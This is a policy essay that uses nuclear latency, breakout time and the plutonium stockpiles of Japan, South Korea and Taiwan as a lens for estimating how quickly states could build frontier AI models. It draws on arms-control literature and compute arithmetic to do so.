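# Nuclear latency as a guide to latent national AI capability

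## What nuclear latency means

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly. Japan is the standard example. It has a large nuclear power industry and can separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, but it has never built a bomb. In *Influence Without Arms*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) counted 33 countries that have had the most sensitive technology for making bomb material at some point since the 1940s. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today.

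When a country could build a nuclear weapon quickly but has not, other governments are unsure what it will do. Rivals might leave it alone for fear of provoking it into building one, take comfort from its restraint, or decide that the weapon is coming anyway and attack before it is built. Scholars have found evidence for all of these reactions but disagree about how much each matters. Fuhrmann concludes that latency strengthens deterrence but also triggers conflict and arms races. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, suspect that its deterrent value may be overstated. Christopher Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, finds the concept hard to pin down but thinks that countries close to having a weapon do seem to gain some deterrent power. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because a few countries have much of what they need to build a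 very capable system but have not built one.

### The three steps to a bomb

A state that wants a nuclear weapon must first obtain fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It must then turn the material into a weapon, with a mechanism that sets off the reaction at the right instant. Finally, it must fit the weapon to a missile or something else that can carry it to a target. Fuhrmann notes that specialists widely agree that obtaining the material is by far the hardest step.

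The material for a nuclear weapon is hard to produce. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive reaction, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a state that wants it must dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. Both enrichment and reprocessing need specialised plants, and a state with a pilot plant still has much to do before it can produce enough material for bombs.

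Those plants also have civilian uses, and the option to build a bomb comes from this overlap. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, while a weapon needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and according to Global Security Review, an online journal on security policy, the greatest technical challenge is building the enrichment infrastructure. A country that has built a centrifuge plant to fuel its power stations has therefore done much of the hard engineering for a bomb. Reprocessing is similar. A power company may want to separate the plutonium from its spent fuel and reuse it in a reactor, but a weapons designer could use the separated plutonium too.

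Reactors alone give a country little nuclear latency. A country that buys its fuel abroad and never reprocesses it has electricity and some trained engineers, but no source of bomb material of its own. For this reason Fuhrmann, like Whitlark and Mehta, counts a country as latent only if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. This rule is clear and can be applied to seventy years of history, but it leaves out a good deal. Joseph Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a 2014 workshop in Washington, also includes expertise, resources and tacit knowledge, which engineers learn through practice and cannot get from a manual alone.

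*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds two requirements to the usual three. Armed forces need procedures for commanding, guarding, moving and using the weapons, and political leaders need a strategy for holding the option open and managing the reaction abroad. Analysts still concentrate on fissile material because it is a bottleneck that outsiders can observe and measure. Material is a sensible place to start, but it is not enough to assess latency. A state may hold plenty of highly enriched uranium and still lack a warhead that fits on a missile, or it may have the missile and the warhead design but lack the uranium.

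### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and allows

Most of the world's governments have accepted a legal limit on how far they may go toward nuclear weapons by joining the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

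The treaty is a bargain between the two groups. The non-nuclear members promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, cameras and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep what Article IV calls an inalienable right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with access to equipment and know-how from abroad. The nuclear-weapon states may not hand over weapons or help anyone else make them, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

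The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit latency. It does not define "manufacture" or limit how much nuclear material a country may accumulate or how highly it may enrich uranium. Enriching uranium above 20 percent and casting uranium or plutonium into metal have few legitimate peaceful uses, yet no general rule bans either. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this. Many governments would give up nuclear weapons only if they could still acquire them in an extreme emergency, and Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

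A country can therefore collect most of what it needs for a nuclear weapon while keeping to the letter of its treaty obligations. The IAEA's routine mandate covers nuclear material but not missiles or warhead engineering. Its inspectors can confirm that a stockpile matches a government's declaration, and in doing so they may lend respectability to a government that is laying the groundwork for a weapon. Levite and Dalton draw the line at making a weapon's cores and components, even if the state has not assembled them. That is a scholarly judgment, and the treaty has no equivalent clause.

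### Latency, hedging, threshold status and weapons programs

The term "nuclear latency" is clearest when it refers only to a country's capability to build nuclear weapons, whatever its government intends. Japan has nuclear latency in this sense. Writers often use the term for both capability and intent, but two countries with identical plants can have quite different plans for them.

Hedging means deliberately keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons. The term is associated with Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again*, an article on why the dozens of nuclear-armed states feared in the 1960s never appeared. Levite argued that this was partly because many governments had chosen a position between racing for the bomb and renouncing it. He gave the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate that rewarded restraint. Sweden is an example of hedging. Vipin Narang's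 *Seeking the Bomb*, a study of the strategies states use to pursue nuclear weapons, describes Sweden as putting the pieces in place to build a weapon later if necessary. Its exploration of a bomb in the 1950s also brought it American cooperation on civilian nuclear energy and, according to Levite and Dalton, a tacit promise of protection.

A threshold state has an advanced form of latency but stops short of building a weapon. By Levite and Dalton's measure, such a state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to make it. Iran is the recent case. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told a television interviewer that the country was like someone who had made the engine and the gearbox of a car, each serving its own purpose. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and the IAEA's director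 general, Rafael Grossi, pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was doing so. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

In an active weapons program, by contrast, the government has decided to build the bomb and is trying to finish it. Fuhrmann's example is Iraq between 1981 and 1991, where the effort stopped only because of the Persian Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed. He notes that governments truly committed to building a bomb seldom give up voluntarily. Historians who look closely at apparent reversals find that many were cases of hedging, in which the government had kept its options open all along.

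Governments do not always fit these categories, and Japan fits them least well. Levite and Dalton use "latency" more narrowly than most, for capabilities that build up without any intention of creating a weapons option, and on their scale such a state is typically more than two years from a bomb. Yet they also judge that Japan could probably build one within months, while seeing little public evidence of any plan to do so. Japan is therefore near the threshold by its timetable but merely latent by its apparent intentions. *Seeking the Bomb* lists it with Sweden as a hedger. IRSEM, the French defence ministry's institute for strategic research, likewise treats Japan's capability as a means of restraining China and North Korea and of pressing Washington for firmer guarantees. The dispute is about what Japanese leaders want from their facilities, which inspectors cannot determine by counting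 centrifuges.

Outsiders have often misjudged governments' nuclear motives. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars were too alarmist, believing that many governments were seeking a bomb when they had little or no desire for one, and seldom considering other explanations for activity that looked like the pursuit of a weapon. The historical totals still give some reason for suspicion. Of the 32 states that Whitlark and Mehta count as having had latency at some time, ten acquired nuclear weapons, seventeen more had a weapons program at some point, and only five never had one. Whitlark and Mehta also find, in a statistical analysis, that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards enrichment and reprocessing, while energy needs generally do not. This average pattern casts doubt on the usual official explanation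 for such plants, but it cannot establish any one government's motives, and a program that a country abandoned forty years ago is weak evidence about the plants it runs now.

### Why a threat needs a promise

To deter someone is to keep him from doing something by making him fear the consequences. The capacity to cause harm is not enough to do this. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, with a character from a Joseph Conrad novel. A chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists carries explosives in his jacket with his hand on the detonator, and the London police leave him alone because they believe he would set them off.

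Schelling adds a condition that people tend to forget. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person also understands that he won't be shot if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop and may have a reason to shoot first. A threat must therefore include a promise of restraint. Schelling observes in an earlier chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that this promise may be implicit. In ordinary deterrence it usually is, and it becomes more believable with each year that nobody crosses the line and nobody fires.

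Latent deterrence is the attempt to discourage an opponent through the ability to build a nuclear weapon without having one. It relies unusually heavily on a promise of restraint. A latent state threatens to build the bomb if it is attacked or put in mortal danger, and promises not to build it otherwise. A rival that trusts the promise has something to lose by attacking, but one that expects the state to build the bomb regardless loses nothing by attacking early and may want to hurry. The same facilities affect both judgments, since a larger enrichment plant makes the threat more credible and the promise less so. Fuhrmann therefore makes restraint a condition for latent deterrence, along with sensitive technology and high stakes.

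### From bombs to AI models

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. To make one, researchers design a large mathematical network and gather an enormous body of text, code and other data. They then run the data through the network on tens of thousands or more accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Over weeks or months, this computation adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. AI latency would be the ability to build a sufficiently capable model this way quickly in a crisis, without keeping one at the frontier in the meantime.

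Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are the natural places to look for latent AI capability, because each supplies something needed to build a frontier model but none has built one. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's accelerators. South Korean firms are the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that accelerators need. Japan is a leading supplier of materials and machinery for chip factories and has a lot of capital.

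Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have a nuclear history, and all three have the United States as their patron, the stronger ally on whose protection a state depends. The United States protects Japan and South Korea under formal commitments and Taiwan under a weaker and vaguer one. Japan's reprocessing capability dates from the 1970s. In the same decade, the United States threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea if the country's leaders continued a weapons effort. According to Levite and Dalton, Taiwanese officials in the 1970s and 1980s were quite explicit about wanting threshold status. Dalton (2019) attributes the regular speculation about hedging in East Asia to technical capability and a dangerous neighbourhood, and both have persisted. Many South Korean politicians now openly call for nuclear latency, and the Japanese government is reviewing its three long-standing principles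 against possessing, making or admitting nuclear weapons.

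## How close a latent state is to a bomb

Scholars have measured how close a state is to a nuclear weapon by counting the plants that make bomb material, estimating how long the state would need to make enough for one bomb, or scoring its wider industrial strength. Japan ranks high on all three measures. South Korea and Taiwan score high on an index of industry, but they are years away from a bomb when the estimate includes how they would get plutonium.

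### Plants and industrial indexes

Fuhrmann's count of 33 countries comes from a database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites. That database grew out of an earlier one, which Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) describe in *Almost nuclear*. They started with the 69 countries that had ever operated a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to have anything more sensitive. They then searched trade journals, press reports and IAEA records country by country, and accepted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. The totals vary a little between versions (Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253), and a few secret plants may still be missing.

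One working plant is enough for a state to count as latent, so Algeria and Romania fall into the same category as Japan. Forty percent of all the plants were only laboratories. Paul Nelson and Sprecher counted only states with large-scale production plants, which left Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. This stricter rule misses some of the most determined governments. It excludes South Africa, which built six bombs in the 1980s. Israel and North Korea also made enough material for weapons without a commercial-scale plant.

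Earlier political scientists judged nuclear latency by a country's general industry. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traces this approach back to Stephen Meyer, who in 1984 scored countries on ten indicators, including steel output, electricity supply and nitric acid production. Meyer could not count a country's explosives and electronics specialists directly, so he checked whether it made cars, radios and televisions. He found 34 states capable of building a bomb in 1982. Richard Stoll later dropped the requirement for uranium deposits, assuming any country could buy uranium abroad, and counted 48 for 1992. His count left out North Korea because it had too little nitric acid and too small a car industry, although it had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor at Yongbyon. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke scored Trinidad and Tobago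 higher than North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

According to Sagan, these indexes measure whether a country could eventually build a bomb without foreign help, but are a poor guide to how quickly it could do so. The confusion between the two also spread outside universities. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, mentioned estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to build nuclear weapons. He said that if they also had the uranium or plutonium, only their good intentions would hold them back. Greenpeace left out the condition about uranium or plutonium and claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within several months.

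The plant count is the better guide to speed because it focuses on the hardest step. It is still crude, since a country with a few grams of plutonium counts the same as one with several tonnes.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to make enough material for one. For uranium, analysts divide the enrichment needed by the amount a country's centrifuges can do in a year. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

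Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect both the quantity of uranium and how far the plant separates its isotopes. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions *f*, *p* and *w*, then:

Separative work = *P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

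Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. A plant that can do 10,000 units a year would need about six and a half months. If the country had already stockpiled enough uranium enriched to 5 percent, the same plant would need only about six weeks, and from 60 percent it would need about four days. (The last two figures assume waste no poorer in uranium-235 than natural uranium, so that the plant can reuse it.) The times fall so sharply because most of the work goes into removing uranium-238 at the beginning, which is also why Iran's 60 percent uranium caused such alarm. Even uranium for power stations has already been through more than three-quarters of the enrichment work that a bomb requires.

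The calculation is idealised, since operators may need time to rearrange their centrifuges, and it covers only the time until the material is ready. The time needed to build a bomb from that material is much harder to estimate. In 2025 an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued from China's experience that Iran could turn weapons-grade uranium into a bomb in as little as three to five weeks, but acknowledged that other experts thought it would need between several months and a year. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes the passage in its *Response to Bulletin Iran article*. The Institute's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*, written before the 2025 attacks, estimated six months for a first crude weapon and two years for a warhead that a missile could carry.

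Japan's breakout time in the strict sense is close to zero, because the country already has far more than one bomb's worth of plutonium.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). That is about 5,550 times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, which is 8 kilograms. Chinese officials and state media cite a similar figure of 5,500 warheads, for example in Guan Pengwei's *日本拥核问题已是现实威胁，专家评析* (2026) in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*.

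More than three-quarters of that plutonium is in Britain and France, where plants separated it from Japanese fuel under contract. The 9.9 tonnes in Japan equal about 1,240 significant quantities. The table gives the Cabinet Office's figures for the end of 2025 and the number of significant quantities in each, at 8 kilograms apiece.

| Where the plutonium is | Kilograms | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
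| Japan: reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 473 |
| Japan: fuel fabrication plant | 3,907 | 488 |
| Japan: reactors and research facilities | 2,224 | 278 |
| United Kingdom | 21,693 | 2,712 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,599 |
| Total | 44,392 | 5,549 |

The stock inside Japan grew by about 1.3 tonnes in 2025, although Japan separated no plutonium that year. The increase came from France, where manufacturers had turned some of Japan's plutonium into reactor fuel and shipped it to the Takahama nuclear power station. The large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, could add much more. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected construction of the plant to finish during the fiscal year but did not expect the plant to recover any plutonium in that period.

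No other non-nuclear-weapon state that reports its plutonium to the IAEA has a stock of separated plutonium comparable to Japan's. At the end of 2024 Germany had none on its territory, Belgium had less than 50 kilograms and Switzerland less than 2. Outsiders now know less about where Japan's plutonium is held. Matsukubo points out in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that the government used to publish details for each facility and process but now combines the holdings of the two organisations that reprocess fuel.

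### From a stockpile to a weapon

Japan's plutonium stockpile is large enough for 1,240 bombs, but how long the first would take depends partly on the plutonium's form. Most of the plutonium in the country is mixed with uranium in oxide powder or finished fuel. Technicians would have to separate the two chemically and convert the plutonium to metal, while protecting themselves from a very toxic material.

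The plutonium is also far from ideal for a bomb. About two-thirds of what Japan holds at home is fissile plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, whereas weapon-grade plutonium is more than 90 percent plutonium-239. Fuel that stays in a power reactor for years accumulates plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. These can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. Other isotopes heat the metal and expose workers to more radiation.

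Experts disagree about how serious an obstacle reactor-grade plutonium is. Matake Kamiya, a scholar of Japan's nuclear policy quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Can Japan Go Nuclear In Months?*, accepts that a country might make a small number of bombs from it but calls doing so extremely dangerous. Bruce Goodwin, a US weapons designer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, rejects the idea that such plutonium is unusable, according to The National Interest's *Can South Korea Build a Nuclear Bomb in 6 Months?*. Both think a bomb is possible, so their disagreement matters more to a government that wants many reliable warheads than to one that would settle for a single crude device.

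Japan may have some weapon-grade plutonium. The EurAsian Times (2026) reported a claim that American experts believe Japan's experimental fast reactor, Joyo, probably produced about 40 kilograms of it, which would be enough for five bombs. The claim comes from a paper that the *South China Morning Post* had quoted, so it is third-hand and deserves caution.

Once they had suitable metal, engineers would still need a design in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium evenly and at exactly the right moment. They might want a nuclear test to prove that it worked. A missile warhead must also be small and light, and it must survive the flight. IAEA inspectors check Japan's plutonium, so a government that took some for weapons would run a high risk of discovery before it had a bomb.

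### Estimates for Japan

Published estimates of Japan's time to a first weapon range from a few days to five years. The shortest comes from Gary Sick, a former White House official, who said in 2007 that experts had told him Japan could build one "over a long weekend". Acton (2007), in *Japan a "long weekend" from the Bomb*, reported the remark and was evidently sceptical of those experts.

Chinese estimates of how quickly Japan could build a bomb vary widely. In October 2026 Dai Huaicheng, secretary general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, said it would take a few weeks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Надо покрутить отвёртку* (2026). He pointed to Japan's advanced industry and its plutonium, which are good evidence that Japan could build a bomb but not of how fast. *Япония способна создать свое ядерное оружие до 2030 года* (2026), a Russian-language article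 from the Latvian outlet bb.lv, gives Chinese experts' estimate as under three years. That includes designing a basic warhead and fitting it to existing delivery systems, possibly without a full test.

The best-known estimate is that Japan could build a bomb in six months. In *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis tried to find the origin of this figure. The earliest mention he found was in a 1986 *Guardian* article, which attributed it to an unnamed local expert. Later writers cited a more exact figure of 183 days from a 1995 Japanese magazine, but they disagreed about which magazine, and Lewis doubted that any of them had seen the article. He also checked the British newspaper report that Levite had relied on for a similar claim. It described a secret government assessment that Japan had all the parts for a bomb, but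 it did not mention six months. Lewis concluded that the figure was wrong.

In August 2025 a senior lawmaker close to Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, told Reuters that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in as little as six months. The Reuters article, which appears on the site of the think tank Defense Priorities as *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), also quotes Jennifer Kavanagh, the think tank's director of military analysis. She thought Japan could build a device small enough for a missile within a couple of years.

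*Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, set out its assumptions more fully. It listed Japan among nine states that already had access to bomb material and estimated that each would need a year to convert the material to metal, design the weapon, make its parts and test it, doing as much as possible at once. The study based its timing on American experience. Sagan objects that it assumed every government would be as competent and as hurried as the United States had been, with firm political support and no serious interference from abroad.

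The longest estimates come from governments. In 1967 American intelligence analysts thought Japan would need three to five years to develop a nuclear warhead for a ballistic missile. In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei* reported that Japanese government experts had given the same estimate for a prototype, at a cost of $1.68 billion to $2.52 billion and with several hundred engineers. The Japanese government denied that the study existed. Lewis found the estimate convincing because the experts were apparently planning a dependable arsenal. They had ruled out the plutonium from Japan's ordinary power reactors and allowed for matching a warhead to a missile.

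Jane Vaynman, in Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006), was less sure. She pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had each taken about four years from scratch, while Japan already had plutonium and an advanced nuclear industry. South Africa intensified its design work in 1974 and was ready to test a device without nuclear material in 1977. Several hundred engineers also seemed few compared with the 5,000 people who had worked on Rokkasho. A Russian news agency quoted an expert who thought that most Japanese nuclear physicists would refuse to take part. Vaynman replied that their opinions would probably shift if the public's did.

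These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because people had different weapons in mind. If Japan would accept a crude, untested device made from power-reactor plutonium, several months to a year is a reasonable estimate, and Levite and Dalton's judgment that it could build a bomb within months fits this case. A warhead that Japan could trust on a missile would probably take at least two years. The claims of days or a few weeks could be right only if Japan had already done most of the weapons work, and there is little public evidence that it has.

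How long a state takes to build a bomb also depends on how urgently its government wants one. Robert Harney and his colleagues listed 196 tasks on the way to a first uranium weapon and estimated that even a crash program would take just under five years. Sagan notes that their schedule included 40 weeks to finalise the design and 24 weeks to check the speed at which one piece of uranium is fired into another. A government that feared invasion might skip much of this. Sagan doubts that any single measure of latency can work, since two countries with the same technology may take different lengths of time to build a bomb.

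### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan have both run power reactors for decades, so their spent fuel contains a great deal of plutonium, but neither has a reprocessing plant to extract it. Neither therefore counts as latent today under Fuhrmann's rule, although both have the car factories, electronics firms and trained engineers that would give them high scores on Meyer's index.

In 1977 Wohlstetter's team put Taiwan, like Japan, one year from a bomb because it had access to bomb material. They put South Korea four years away, the time they thought it would need to build a reprocessing plant, and assumed that it could do the weapons work meanwhile. Taiwan has since lost that advantage under American pressure, so on the same reasoning it would now need about as long as South Korea.

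The historical record suggests that four years may be optimistic. A 2005 study by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that 19 countries had taken an interest in reprocessing and 13 had succeeded. On average they took six years to reach a pilot plant and ten to produce significant quantities of plutonium. Sagan warns against treating such averages as forecasts, because they mix rich industrial countries with poor ones and export controls have since tightened. South Korea's industry is stronger than that of most countries in the sample, which should shorten the work, but foreign suppliers would be much warier now.

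The National Interest reports that the nuclear engineer Suh Kune-yull said South Korea, too, could build a bomb in six months, without explaining how. Goodwin argues that reactor-grade plutonium can work in a bomb, which removes one objection to the claim, but someone would still have to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. Six months would be plausible only if South Korea had built a reprocessing plant beforehand, openly or in secret.

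## What a latent capacity to build frontier AI would be

The idea of AI latency comes directly from the nuclear case. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes it as a strategy for Europe, which would settle for a "good enough" model, but does not estimate how long building one would take. Published figures on training runs suggest that a country with the chips, electricity, staff and data already in place could repeat the largest known run in about six months, though the leading developers would have moved on by then.

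### The proposal for Europe

Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that Europe has to use AI throughout its economy and public services or fall behind, but that the best models come from American and Chinese companies. They reject building a full set of digital technologies in Europe, which by an estimate they cite would cost $300 billion and take a decade, when defence spending already strains budgets. They also reject the adoption-first strategy of economists such as Luis Garicano, who would accept that Europe cannot compete at the frontier and concentrate on using AI. They think this strategy makes economic sense but would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on if it lost access to the best models.

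The proposed alternative has five elements. A permanent laboratory would practise adapting the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Governments would pay for high-quality data and for shared computing power on European soil. They would train and keep engineers who know the whole process, from preparing data to testing a finished model, so that this knowledge is not held only by foreign suppliers. Public bodies would buy some open-source software and get used to switching between model suppliers, so that they could switch in an emergency. Finally, the participating governments would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and would start a full-scale effort if one came.

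Singapore already does something like the first of these. Its state-backed SEA-LION program further trains open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, without trying to compete with frontier companies.

The trigger might be a sudden export restriction, a split between regulators, or the loss of access to foreign models in critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. They doubt that all of Europe would agree quickly, so they would begin with a smaller coalition. Each member would need some capability of its own, such as the AI company Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain.

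### Objections to AI latency

The trigger is the weakest part of the proposal. NATO's members have forces ready to respond to an attack, whereas activating AI latency would only start a months-long project. Governments would have to decide early, while the evidence of a crisis was still ambiguous. A foreign supplier might also raise its prices, hold back its newest models and restrict a few uses without any single step crossing the agreed threshold.

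The same crisis could cut off the chips Europe would need to build its own models. A government willing to block access to its companies' models could also block exports of accelerators, and even Mistral trains on Nvidia chips. Computing power in Europe would solve this problem only if the chips arrived before the crisis.

Other critics would say that latency costs too much or achieves too little. Those who would put AI adoption first could argue that the money and engineers would do more good in ordinary businesses. Ward-Jackson and McBride reply that engineers who adapt models would also add to growth in peacetime, and that smaller companies would gain government contracts. *Europe 2031*, an essay on European AI policy, calls for the most ambitious political agenda in the continent's post-war history and warns that Europe will otherwise lose the ability to shape its own future. Anyone who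 shares that view will find latency inadequate because it provides only a second-rate fallback.

Ward-Jackson and McBride also claim that latency would provide deterrence, but almost all of their argument concerns resilience, the ability to keep things running after a disruption. Even the case for resilience depends on how quickly a country could build its fallback and how far behind the frontier that fallback would be.

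### An AI counterpart to breakout time

Breakout time for a bomb covers only the time needed to make the fissile material. An estimate for AI has to cover more, because a developer needs accelerators, a building with electricity, experienced staff, and training data before it can start. It can look for all of these at once, so this stage takes as long as the slowest one to obtain. The estimate also has to include the time needed to train and refine the model.

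Time to a frontier model = longest wait (chips, power, staff or data) + training run + refinement

Electricity may take the longest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from a research organisation that tracks AI, reports that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A country with a suitable site already running would avoid most of this wait, and might find chips there too. Epoch AI notes that a large part of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top AI companies, so a government could try to rent or requisition accelerators that now do other work. This may get harder, because the top companies could take a much larger share within a few years.

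Staff and data are harder to quantify. Engineers, like weapons designers, learn much of their craft by practice, and a team that had never trained a large model would probably waste some of its first attempts. That is a good reason to have a permanent laboratory, even if its models are mediocre.

The length of the training run is easier to calculate. AI researchers measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the country has 50,000 accelerators. Each has a top speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second but sustains only 35 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Then:

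5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 0.35 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11.4 million seconds, or about 130 days

The size of the run is the best supported of these inputs. It is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest known training run. Epoch labels the estimate speculative, and runs since Grok 4's release in July 2025 may well have been larger. The speed and the 35 percent are assumptions. The run would take 185 days if the chips sustained 25 percent, and 93 days if they sustained 50 percent.

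A cluster of 50,000 such accelerators would have the computing power of roughly 125,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, 12 times as much. Since the largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, a cluster one-twelfth the size might need less than 100 megawatts. A country might find that much power at an existing site, though it is less clear whether it could keep such a run secret.

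After the main run, developers refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This can make a large difference. Mistral refined its latest model for three more weeks after releasing a preview in October 2026. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the model's score rose from 28 to 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. One to two months is a reasonable allowance for the whole stage, though a new team might need more.

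The whole effort would take about six months if the country already had the chips, power, staff and data, and about 18 months if it first spent a year gathering them.

### A moving target

The standard for frontier AI keeps rising, while the standard for a working nuclear bomb is fixed. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A bomb needs no more plutonium than it did in 1945, and a crude one could still destroy a city even if a rival had a thousand better ones.

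A project that takes 18 months to reach the level of computation that was the frontier when it began would finish about 11 times behind, because at fivefold growth a year the frontier grows by a factor of 5^1.5, or about 11, in that time. Epoch AI gives a likely range of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which would put the project between 8 and 15 times behind.

The project could instead aim for the size that frontier runs will have reached in 18 months. If today's frontier were Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the project would need about 5.6 × 10²⁷. The table shows what this requires, with the same assumptions about the accelerators as before.

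| Operations in the run | Accelerators | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 24,000 | 9 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 130 days |
| 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 50,000 | 4 years |
| 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 560,000 | 130 days |

Neither way of doing the larger run looks practical for a latent country. Epoch AI reports economic reasons to expect runs longer than about nine months to be a poor choice, which rules out the four-year run. The shorter run needs 560,000 accelerators, nearly as much computing power as all of Colossus 2. A country starting from nothing would need about two years to build a site that size, and by then the frontier would have grown 25-fold.

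Being 11 times behind in computation does not make a model 11 times worse. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many tests into one score, and the top score rises by about 14 points a year. A model that only matched today's best would be about 21 points behind in 18 months, whereas the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 8. The project would probably do better, because it could use 18 months of improvements in training methods. Differences in method can outweigh large differences in computation. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, at 150.0 against 147.4, although Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that it took about an eighth as much computation.

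How much the gap matters depends on what the country wants the model for. A hospital system that loses its foreign supplier needs a model that can do the same work as before, and that standard changes slowly, so "good enough" is a sensible goal. An army defending its computer networks against an opponent with the newest model needs to keep up with that opponent, and a model that was good enough last year may fail.

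### Open-weight models and distillation

A country in a crisis could download an open-weight model and continue training it on its own data for a small fraction of the original cost. This would be a little like starting a bomb program with uranium already enriched to 60 percent, because someone else would have done most of the work.

The best open-weight models are close behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models, whose owners keep the weights private, by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by test, and was about seven months on questions about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It may also be longer in practice, because developers can train their models to pass public tests. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026)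 judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks and other multi-step jobs that earned the American company Anthropic its revenue.

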